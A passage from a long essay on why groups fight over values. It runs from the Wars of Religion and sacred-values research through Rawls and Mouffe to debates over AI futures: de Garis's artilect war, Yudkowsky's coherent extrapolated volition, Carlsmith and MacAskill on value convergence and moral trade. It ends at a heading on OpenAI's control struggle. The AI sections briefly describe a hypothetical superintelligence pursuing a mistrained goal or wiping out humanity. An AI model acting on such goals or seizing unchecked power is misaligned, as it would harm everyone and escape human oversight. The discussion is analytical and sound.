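Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms of the Peace of Westphalia void, but the signatories had expected this and had agreed in advance to ignore any such protest. The treaties still left out smaller sects, and the Habsburgs kept almost full control over religion in Austria and Bohemia. The negotiators kept religion in politics by writing religious identity into the Empire's constitution and giving each side a veto. Bolton (2024), in *Security, Society, and the Perennial Struggles over the Sacred*, finds that much of the theory of international relations nonetheless assumes they took religion out of politics.

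### Religion or state-building

Cavanaugh calls these wars the "birthpangs of the State" and thinks kings and nobles fought them mainly to build up central power or to resist it. He thinks the usual story, that the modern state arose to keep warring believers apart, is backwards. He finds that story in liberal philosophers such as John Rawls and Judith Shklar.

Several alliances crossed religious lines, which supports Cavanaugh's view. When Lutheran princes beat Charles V in 1552, the Catholic king of France helped them and Germany's Catholic princes stayed neutral. In the Thirty Years' War, a Lutheran elector helped the Catholic emperor reconquer Bohemia, while Cardinal Richelieu, France's chief minister, paid for a Swedish army of 36,000 to fight the emperor in Germany. The last thirteen years of the war were largely a struggle between two Catholic dynasties, the Habsburgs and the Bourbons.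 Cavanaugh adds that the kings of France and Spain, who had already won control over church appointments in their countries, stayed Catholic. Rulers without such control, as in England and Scandinavia, had more to gain by breaking with Rome.

He even calls the phrase "wars of religion" an anachronism, because people did not yet think of religion as a set of beliefs separate from politics. Benedict answers that they did. French documents from around 1560 are full of references to the "two religions" in the kingdom, and a Protestant treatise of 1573 distinguishes wars for religion from wars for territory or honour. Writers at the time already argued over whether faith or the ambition of great nobles had caused the troubles.

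Benedict's evidence about ordinary people is harder to reconcile with the idea that these were wars of state-building. Historians who studied individual French towns found that order often broke down before the formal wars began. They also found that neither grain prices nor conflicts between economic groups explained the pattern of massacres and smashing of religious images. Noble rivalry does not explain the sides very well either, since in 1562 the heads of the Guise and Montmorency families, the great rivals at court, joined forces against the Protestants.

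Rulers' motives are harder to establish, and official declarations can hide a religious aim behind a political pretext. Cavanaugh describes Charles V's attack on the Lutheran princes as an attempt to consolidate imperial authority. Charles announced that he was punishing them for breaking the peace, but Benedict cites a letter in which Charles told his sister that his true goal was to roll back Protestantism.

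The mixture of motives also changed over time. In the first two-thirds of the French wars, the main issue was how freely Protestants could worship. From 1584, when Henry of Navarre became heir to the throne, it was whether a Protestant could be king. In the war of 1574 to 1576, Huguenots even allied with discontented Catholics, and the Venetian ambassador reported that their manifestos said little about religion. Faith explains why neighbours in French towns killed each other much better than it explains why a cardinal hired Lutheran soldiers. In an interview, the Centre for Public Christianity's *On state-making*, Cavanaugh makes the more modest claim that the rise of the state was one of the causes, which fits the evidence well.

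The wars therefore provide real but limited support for the escalation claim. Rival views of salvation divided people into sides and gave many of them a reason to kill, but did not prevent alliances across the religious divide or long periods of peace within the Empire.

### Can anyone divide a holy place?

A king is either Catholic or Protestant, and parents can't bring up one child in both faiths. When a disputed good can't be split, the bargaining range in Fearon's model may seem to disappear. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, but the dispute is over a shrine worth 100 that only one of them can hold. Whichever side doesn't get the shrine is left with nothing, which is worse for that side than war.

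Powell (2006) replies in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is already a kind of lottery for the shrine, but one with heavy losses. A and B could hold a real lottery with the same odds and avoid those losses. If the shrine is worth 100 to each side and war would take 10 from each, a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each expects from war. Taking turns gives much the same result if A holds the shrine for six years in every ten.

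But the loser of the draw gets nothing, whereas by going to war B could still expect 30 and A could expect 50, so neither would have any reason to accept a loss. Both can see this beforehand. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway. The obstacle is that no one can enforce the outcome. The history of Osnabrück supports his argument, since Catholics and Protestants there shared an apparently indivisible throne by taking turns for about 150 years, under treaties that outside powers had guaranteed.

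Powell's argument also casts doubt on the idea that some things are indivisible by nature. He cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who finds that people come to see a disputed territory as indivisible as the dispute drags on, and Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether it seems indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim. But Powell's solution requires both sides to care only about their chances of getting the shrine. A believer may see drawing lots for it as a betrayal and refuse at any odds.

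### Taboo trade-offs and sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. Nations as well as churches can have them. Bolton follows the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating the sacred as whatever a community sets apart and forbids people to violate, which could be a flag or a homeland.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) studied how people judge someone who even considers such a trade. Their participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on an operation to save a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against a secular one. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he finally saved the boy. They admired him more for taking his time when he faced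 a tragic trade-off, between one sacred value and another, and had to choose between two dying children.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki (2007) applied this distinction to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza about giving up land, 535 Palestinian refugees about giving up the right to return to homes in Israel, and 719 Palestinian students about sovereignty over Jerusalem. They counted the issue as sacred to anyone who said that no benefit, however great, could justify compromising on it. Nearly half of the settlers, just over half of the students and more than four-fifths of the refugees said this.

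Each participant then read one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. In the basic deal, the participant's side gave up what was in dispute in return for peace. The second deal added a material benefit, such as a large amount of aid. In the third, the other side offered no material benefit but also gave up something it held sacred. The researchers asked how much anger or disgust the deal would provoke and how far people would support violence against it.

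Among those who held the issue sacred, the added material benefit increased both outrage and support for violence, even though it improved the deal. A symbolic concession from the other side reduced both. People who wanted to keep the land or the right but did not treat it as sacred did not react against the material benefit in this way. One likely explanation is that money made a painful sacrifice seem like a sale, while a matching sacrifice from the other side made it a tragic trade-off of the kind that Tetlock's participants could respect.

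Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2008) heard something similar from political leaders. Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, angrily rejected giving up the right of return in exchange for American aid, but said that an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 would be a beginning, though not enough by itself. The effect also appears outside religion and this conflict. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found that a small minority of Iranians had come to regard their country's nuclear programme as sacred, and that offering these people economic rewards to give it up made them more hostile to a deal.

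These studies measured what people said about imaginary deals. Few participants would ever negotiate a treaty, and nobody knows how many who expressed support for violence would have taken part in it. The researchers could randomly assign the deals but not the values, so people who hold an issue sacred may react differently for some other reason, such as distrust of whoever offers the money. Much of the later work also comes from an overlapping group of researchers. One of these papers, the review *What Sustains Wars*, warns that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire. It also quotes the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept Israel's existence. Such an opponent may reject every symbolic concession that the other side could make and still survive.

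People also hold some absolute values less firmly than they claim. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who had said they would never trade off a value backed down when given a counterexample, or when the harm to the value was small and unlikely. Negotiators may also call an ordinary demand sacred to avoid compromising on it.

Circumstances can make a value sacred, too. Hammad Sheikh and colleagues (2012) found that people who took part in religious rituals more often treated their political preferences as sacred, particularly when they thought their group was under threat. If threat has this effect, war may create some of the sacred values that later make peace harder to reach, much as the French massacres left both sides with dead to avenge.

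*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* is more hopeful. It compares how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible deals, and finds that both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The popular deals combined practical gains, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. So ordinary people on both sides had room to bargain, even in a conflict full of sacred claims. But a deal that suits the average respondent may still enrage a minority who would fight to stop it. Exposure to violence also made agreement less likely.

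### Rawls on lasting disagreement

None of this explains why sincere people reach such different views of the good. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls attributed much of this disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence on important questions is often complex and conflicting. Two people may agree about which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague, so hard cases require interpretation. People's whole experience shapes their judgments, and in a modern society that experience differs greatly from person to person. Many questions have strong moral considerations on both sides. No society has room for every value, so its members must choose which to give up.

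A person can be intelligent, honest and fair-minded and still face all these difficulties. Rawls therefore expected free institutions to produce permanent disagreement about religion and the good life, and thought a state could keep everyone to a single doctrine only by oppression. His argument resembles Madison's about faction, with less emphasis on self-interest. Rawls's argument supports the disagreement claim but gives no reason to expect violence, because a person who accepts that others can reasonably disagree has less cause to force them to conform.

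Rawls used the sixteenth-century settlements as his example of a truce, or *modus vivendi*. Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other because they had to, and either side would have stopped if it had grown strong enough. A settlement is more than a truce if people would keep its rules even after their own side became dominant.

Rawls thought a truce could develop into an arrangement that passes this test. People first accept constitutional liberties for lack of a better option. Most do not hold their religious or moral doctrines as a tight system, so they can become attached to liberties that work well without feeling that they have betrayed their beliefs. Parties that need votes from outside their own faith learn to give reasons that outsiders can accept. Eventually each group supports the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own beliefs, a result he called an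 overlapping consensus.

The Catholic Church is perhaps the best example. Innocent X had condemned Westphalia, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, based on the dignity of the human person. Sceptics can answer that the Church had by then long lost the power to impose its faith in most countries, so the change of principle may only have acknowledged that loss. France shows that time alone is not always enough. After 87 years under the Edict of Nantes, its king still saw Protestantism as an error to eliminate.

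### Mouffe's objection

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that Rawls hides a conflict instead of resolving it. His consensus includes only "reasonable" doctrines, meaning those that accept the basic terms of a liberal society. Mouffe sees this as a political decision to exclude certain opponents, presented as a neutral moral standard. She argues that every social order depends on some such exclusion, and that people who cannot see it as a choice cannot contest it.

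Mouffe does not want to abolish the exclusions. Her alternative to antagonism, in which enemies try to destroy each other, is agonism, from the Greek word for a contest. Agonists are adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views and share a commitment to liberty and equality, but disagree deeply about what these mean. She thinks democracies need strong, visible disagreement between parties, because citizens who see no real choice may turn to movements that treat opponents as moral enemies.

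The religious settlements support Mouffe's argument about exclusion. The princes at Augsburg called their agreement a general peace, but it excluded every faith except Catholicism and Lutheranism. Rawls has a partial defence, since people with unreasonable doctrines keep their ordinary rights in his scheme unless they threaten the liberty of others, and lose only the power to shape its basic principles. Mouffe also depends on shared rules more than her language suggests. Her adversaries must already agree not to destroy each other, which requires something like Rawls's truce, and she says little about how enemies would reach that point.

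### When common rules last

Most of the arrangements that let Catholics and Protestants live under common rules depended on neither side being able to win outright. The separate votes in the Diet and the alternation at Osnabrück lasted because a side that broke the rules could expect others to retaliate. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate took over a church in Heidelberg that Calvinists had been using. Protestant princes responded by closing Catholic churches in their own lands, and he gave the building back within a year. Once the Huguenots had lost their strongholds, their only such protection was the king's other wars.

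Some protections depend less on the balance of power. Fixing a date to determine who owned church property gave even strong princes less to gain from converting. Symbolic concessions can lower anger without giving either side more soldiers, and they come close to moral trade, in which parties with different moral views each get more of what they value. A right to emigrate lets people escape a ruler whose religion they reject. But a strong enough ruler can ignore the date, withdraw the concession and close the border, as Louis XIV tried to do.

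Only a belief that the rules are right in themselves would restrain a side that could win. That belief is the slowest of these conditions to develop, and it is very hard for opponents to verify, because a side that is only waiting until it can win will claim to hold it too. A weaker side therefore has good reason to ask for garrisons as well.

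## Whether people would agree on a good future after reflection

In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that brain-like computers would create the main political issue of the twenty-first century. In 2005 he published a book, *The Artilect War*, forecasting a world war over it. In a 2008 paper with the same title, he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain.

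The people Hugo de Garis calls Cosmists want to build artilects, machines far more intelligent than humans. They see human life as short and trivial beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and would be proud to serve as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. The Terrans oppose building artilects because the machines might come to regard people as pests and wipe them out, and because they are horrified by the thought of their children becoming something alien. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which the Terrans think is no better.

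De Garis expects the Terrans to strike first. They could not defeat an artilect once it existed, so they would have to kill the Cosmists before anyone finished building one. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. This is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. It depends on a factual question as well as a difference over ends, because Terrans who feared only extermination would have no reason to attack if everyone knew that artilects would leave people alone. Separating the machines from people might also help. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) compares de Garis's forecast with one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought peace might hold for a time if the machines lived in space and left the Earth alone.

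The evidence for the forecast is thin. De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, although no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the second. He also asks his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and the result is usually between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against. He concludes that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also says that most of these people are, like him, deeply ambivalent, and people who can see both sides seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination.

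A milder version of the split already exists. The writer Daniel Faggella argues that humanity should aim to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than fear it. On the other side, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should build AI tools that people can control, not autonomous systems that could replace people. His case rests partly on the factual claim that nobody knows how to control such systems. But some people would object to a world without humans even if its machines were happy and wise, and better engineering could not settle that disagreement.

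### Coherent extrapolated volition

Researchers who try to align AI, or make it pursue the goals people intend, are often asked "aligned with whom?" *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave one of the earliest detailed answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

He answered first that the designers' wishes will not matter until someone works out how to give a superintelligence a goal and make it keep that goal. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmed an AI, he replied that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who were likely to build a superintelligence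 first and would do just as badly. On this view, people who fight over control of AI are fighting over something that would harm the winner too.

If any winner would lose control of the AI, that is a good reason not to fight over it. But that reason weakens as engineers get better at controlling AI, because the winner then gets something worth having. It also applies only to those who believe it, so a government that trusts its own engineers has as much reason to seek control as before.

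The second part of Yudkowsky's answer is about what to do with a superintelligence that people can control. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

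Yudkowsky names three ways the extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable. Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would need much more agreement to steer the world toward one particular future than to rule one out. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut itself down safely.

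One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over how the AI starts out. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Other people cannot advise a programmer to hand the world to them, because the programmer will delete their names before reading the advice. They have to recommend a general policy, and few would recommend listening to Dennis. Yudkowsky then imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give an atheist writing the same program. They could not expect him to obey the Qur'an, so they would tell him to consider what he and everyone else would want if they were wiser, and the atheist would give them the same advice.

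But each side accepts this procedure partly because it expects reflection to favor its own views. The programmers assume that everyone who reflected long enough would accept Islam. Yudkowsky says he would not want them to preview the result and discover that everyone ends up an atheist, since they might then be tempted to interfere. So the procedure removes the motive to fight only while the parties are confident that reflection will favor them or don't know where it leads.

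He also considered letting each person's AI follow that person's wishes alone. He rejected this as a starting point because humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would be permanent. Under a collective process, however, a large majority might overrule people whose deepest values differ from its own.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values will not converge among the main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal, parts of which he thought were out of date within days of writing it. He had allowed for this problem by having the AI leave options open where people's wishes diverge, but it would have little to do on a question where nearly all their wishes diverge.

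### Whether humans would ruin the future for each other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined that possibility in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The "atheism" of the title is a refusal to trust anyone or anything else with great power. Yudkowsky distrusts AI in this way but has some faith in human beings, and Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports the difference. The argument has roughly these steps:

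1. Some agent will become powerful enough to reshape the whole future to suit its values.
2. If its values differ even slightly from yours, the future it creates will be worth almost nothing to you.
3. Other people's values differ at least slightly from yours.
4. Reflection would not remove these differences.
5. So a future shaped by almost anyone else would be worth almost nothing to you.

Yudkowsky defends the second step with examples. If an AI shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might replay one perfect experience forever. If it did not care about contact with reality, it might put everyone into pleasant simulations. More generally, two measures that give similar results in familiar cases can give very different results in extreme ones. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and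 then go to opposite ends of the map.

On the third step, Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with the repeated bliss or the simulations that Yudkowsky regards as disasters. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both support curing malaria, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the galaxies with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer them empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families.

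The fourth step relies on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Without such facts, only their starting values and a wish for consistency guide people as they reflect, so they may end up with very different values. Yudkowsky uses this argument to explain why an AI's values would drift away from ours. Humans start out closer to one another than to an AI, but Carlsmith sees no proof that they start out close enough to agree after reflection. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should not trust even yourself after reading a book that changed your mind.

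How much a small difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. Suppose two people care about beauty and knowledge. One gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. If value rises in proportion to resources, the first person would spend everything on beauty, and the second would still get two-thirds of their best possible result (0.4 instead of 0.6). If each good has diminishing returns, so that value rises with the square root of what is spent on it, the first person would buy some of both, and the second would get 92 per cent of their best result. The difference in weights is fairly harmless in this example, but a small difference about what has value at all can be ruinous. If each person thinks that only one exact kind of experience has any value, and they choose different kinds, the second gets nothing.

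Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal for an AI. He also thinks the argument draws attention to the first step. People already live with others they would not trust as absolute rulers, and they rely on checks and balances to prevent such rule. But spreading power among many agents does not help if none of them cares about anything good, so he thinks agents with good values also need some real power.

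One reader of the essay objected that if powerful beings with different values made the world worse for us, population growth would too, since every new person has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion for that reason, because other people also invent things and trade with us. Another reader answered that Carlsmith is worried about a dictator who remakes the galaxies, not about neighbours. That answer seems right, and it implies that the danger comes from different values combined with unchecked power.

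Another reader observed that people often want others to get what those others want. If I want you to get what you value, then giving me more power need not move the future away from your values, however strange I find them. This may be the best reply to the second step, but it requires that people still care about others after reflecting and gaining great power. Even people who cared nothing for each other could agree to build an AI that fed everybody if they all wanted plenty of food.

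A third objection is that people's theories differ more than their conduct. Many people who disagree in a survey about whether to endanger one person to save ten might act much alike if they were responsible for the decision. If so, someone who gained great power might revise their theory and keep their ordinary instincts. Others doubted that anyone's instincts would survive absolute power. One said he would not trust even himself with it, because he could reflect well only among equals who could argue back.

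### Why careful reflection may not bring agreement

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a fuller account of how far reflection could help. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They call such a future "mostly great" and ask whether people would steer toward it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one way to reach a good future, which they call WAM-convergence. Most people with power would come to hold the same moral view (widespread), the view would be correct or very nearly so (accurate), and they would act on it (motivational). People would also have to want to do whatever turns out to be best, not just pursue a cause they already believe is best. If all this were likely, even a world dictatorship might turn out well, since the dictator would eventually discover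 what was good and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

People's present agreement on goods such as health and wealth is weak evidence that they would agree on a good future after reflection. People with very different goals all find these goods useful. Once technology can provide them in abundance, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their aims may diverge. Someone who values only pleasure might want a mind that feels uniform bliss and has hardly any desires. Someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying desires would see little value in that mind. People also conform to avoid being penalized. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, hardly anyone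 has reflected for long, so people's views may be close now only because they have had little time to diverge.

The spread of democracy and civil rights may not show that people are gradually discovering moral truths, because we judge that progress by values that the same history gave us. The trend may also have arisen because liberal societies did better in an industrial economy, an advantage that could end once human labour has no economic value. Many earlier reforms succeeded because the victims organised and protested. Chickens cannot do this, and designers could make digital workers that never complain.

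AI advisers would help people correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. This should remove some of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, but people would still differ in how they weigh one value against another. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Many would also reject the advice. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after centuries of reflection, you would see no justification for buying it when a stranger needs the money more.

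Wealth might make people more generous, because they tire of extra luxuries sooner than they run out of people to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this will raise the share of spending that is altruistic, but they doubt it will be enough. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wants are also hard to satisfy fully, such as the wish to keep extending one's life or to own more galaxies than a rival.

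Their main argument covers both major views about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for everyone to find, which makes agreement more likely. But people may find the correct view strange or even repellent. According to internalists, sincerely believing that something is wrong gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices of them, much as they avoid a lecture about giving to charity. According to externalists, a person can hold the belief without any such motive, so everyone might agree on what is right and keep acting as before.

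If anti-realism is true, what is good for a person to promote depends in some way on that person's own attitudes, perhaps the ones they would have after reflection. People would then be more willing to act on their conclusions but have less reason to reach the same ones as anyone else. To want the same future, even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the chance that shared human preferences would lead to agreement on all of this with the chance that two people would pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

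This pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that few possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one. If many would be, people could disagree about the details and lose very little. MacAskill once thought that a future in which humanity survives would achieve, on average, less than 1 per cent of its potential value. While working on these questions, he has raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

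Moorhouse and MacAskill advise people to act as if values will converge, even those who expect no agreement and might therefore try to seize as much power as possible. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power and manage to increase it a hundredfold. If nobody's values converge, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate this might raise the value of the future, by your standards, by about a millionth of what it would be if you ruled everything. If values converge widely, you could probably do more good by slightly reducing the risk of extinction. This reasoning works for an ordinary person, but it is much less reassuring about a president or the head of an AI company, who might have a real chance of gaining a large share of all power.

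### Trade between moral views

People who will never agree may still be able to make a deal. In moral trade, one person might start recycling in return for a neighbour's promise to stop littering, and both think the world is better for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most promising route to a mostly great future. It requires only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to hold the correct view and care enough to act on it, if they can bargain with everyone else.

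Suppose that faction A values resources in proportion to their amount, while faction B wants one thriving human civilisation and is fully content with 1 per cent of all resources. Each side values its best outcome at 1 and having nothing at 0. If they fight at even odds and the winner takes everything, each can expect 0.5 on average, before counting the damage. If they agree that A gets 99 per cent and B gets 1 per cent, A has 0.99 and B has 1. Both do far better than by fighting, although they still disagree as much as before about what is good.

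The result changes if A regards what B does with its share as an atrocity. B might keep animals or digital minds in conditions that A considers torture. Let *h* be the harm that A sees in this. The settlement is then worth 0.99 − *h* to A. Losing a war would not spare A the atrocity, because a victorious B would do the same thing on its 1 per cent, so A expects 0.5 − 0.5*h* from fighting. A's gain from settling is the difference between the two, 0.49 − 0.5*h*:

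| Harm that A sees (*h*) | A's value from the split | A's expected value from a fight | A's gain from settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

If *h* is above 0.98, A would rather fight than accept the split, even though B is asking for only a hundredth of the resources and the factions are evenly matched. If fighting also reduces A's payoff by 0.1, the threshold rises to 1.18. A stronger A would fight at a much lower *h*. With a 90 per cent chance of winning and *h* at 0.5, A expects 0.85 from war and only 0.49 from the split. If A saw no atrocity, it would prefer the split at the same odds, by 0.99 to 0.90. A's attitude resembles what race models call enmity.

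A and B may still be able to make a deal if B can do without the practice. Suppose B's civilisation would be worth 0.8 to B without the animals or the captive minds. B could promise to give them up in return for its 1 per cent, which would leave A with 0.99 and B with 0.8, both well above what they could expect from an even fight. But if the practice is all B wants, or if B holds it sacred and will not bargain over it, nothing A can offer will help. A would also need some way to check that B was keeping its promise.

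Trade works best between people who want different things. One group might want the Milky Way because it is home, while another does not care where its galaxies are. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. Those who value happiness and those who value wisdom, for example, could create beings who are both happy and wise. Similar moral views can make trade harder. Two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If B, like A, always wanted more resources, an even split would give each of them 0.5, which is what a fight would give them before subtracting the losses from fighting. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that many people's values will lead them to always want more resources once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

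People who care only a little about others could also gain by acting together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a pound spent on himself at 1 and a pound spent by anyone on ending factory farming at 0.01. Nobody would give a pound alone, but if all of them gave one, each would lose 1 and gain 10. They would need a binding agreement, though, because each would do better if only the others paid.

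### Threats and other obstacles

The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied the problem in depth. They note that researchers publish little about it, partly because spreading such ideas could make threats more likely.

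Even a few threats could do great damage if carried out. Suppose each of two groups holds half of all resources, and the same resources can produce ten times as much harm as good, judged by the victims' values. If one group carries out a threat using a twentieth of all resources, it destroys as much value as the other can create with its half. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A law against threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every faction would agree to one or that it would last.

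Several other things could prevent a good outcome. Competition might shape the future without anyone having chosen it, or a false but catchy belief might spread and become impossible to dislodge. An early lock-in could fix the future's course before people had time to reflect. A majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values above everything else.

Concentrated power is the obstacle most relevant to a contest for control. If a handful of people hold all the power, any of them is less likely to have the right values, and people outside the group who do have those values may have nothing to trade. In the example, B can get its 1 per cent because it has an even chance of winning a war. If A were certain to win, it would have no selfish reason to leave B anything.

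### Postponing the choice

If nobody yet knows what the best future is, people could agree to decide later. The negotiators at Augsburg similarly put off the question of doctrine. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what it values, and only then take irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy. Supporters call the middle stage the long reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker cites a suggestion from the Global Priorities Institute that it might last tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has mentioned a million.

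The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that enforcing the postponement would take a world government, not the bare minimum of binding international rules that Ord hopes for. Many small decisions about work, family or technology add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson also doubts that the postponement would ever end. People would grow used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever.

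Two other critics doubt that the reflection would work. Hanson quotes Stocker's argument that people could not solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and to make moral progress. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has different values. He has described a future with very little of what people now care about and does not seem to find it undesirable, so he has less reason to want a pause that would protect present values. This may explain why the long reflection does not appeal to Hanson, but not how anyone could enforce one without a dangerous amount of power.

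MacAskill's more recent proposal, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), is less specific. He uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody yet knows what that would be. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can see that they should climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which chooses a final destination now, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when AI raises many huge problems at once.

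MacAskill borrows the idea of primary goods from Rawls, who used the term for things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He would add conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but other forms might allow much more to change in the meantime.

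Factions that disagree about which final outcome is best could all want most of these things, which makes viatopia easier to agree on than any utopia. They might still disagree about how long to wait. Someone dying of a disease that a more advanced AI could cure loses far more from delay than someone who cares mainly about the next million years.

A weaker form of Hanson's objection also applies here. MacAskill wants viatopia to be hard to overturn, so someone would have to keep it stable. A single power strong enough to restrain every faction could also make the final choice by itself. Several powers could guarantee the arrangement together, as France and Sweden guaranteed the Peace of Westphalia, but they would have to keep one another from breaking it until the reflection ended.

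## The fight for control of OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as an attempt to keep any single owner from controlling advanced AI. Within two years its founders were fighting over who should control the company. Outsiders can follow the quarrel closely because both sides have published private messages. OpenAI posted some in 2024 to defend itself, and a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk made many more public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Opponents in a lawsuit chose much of this material, and one reader of the collection remarks that people discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

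### A counterweight to Google

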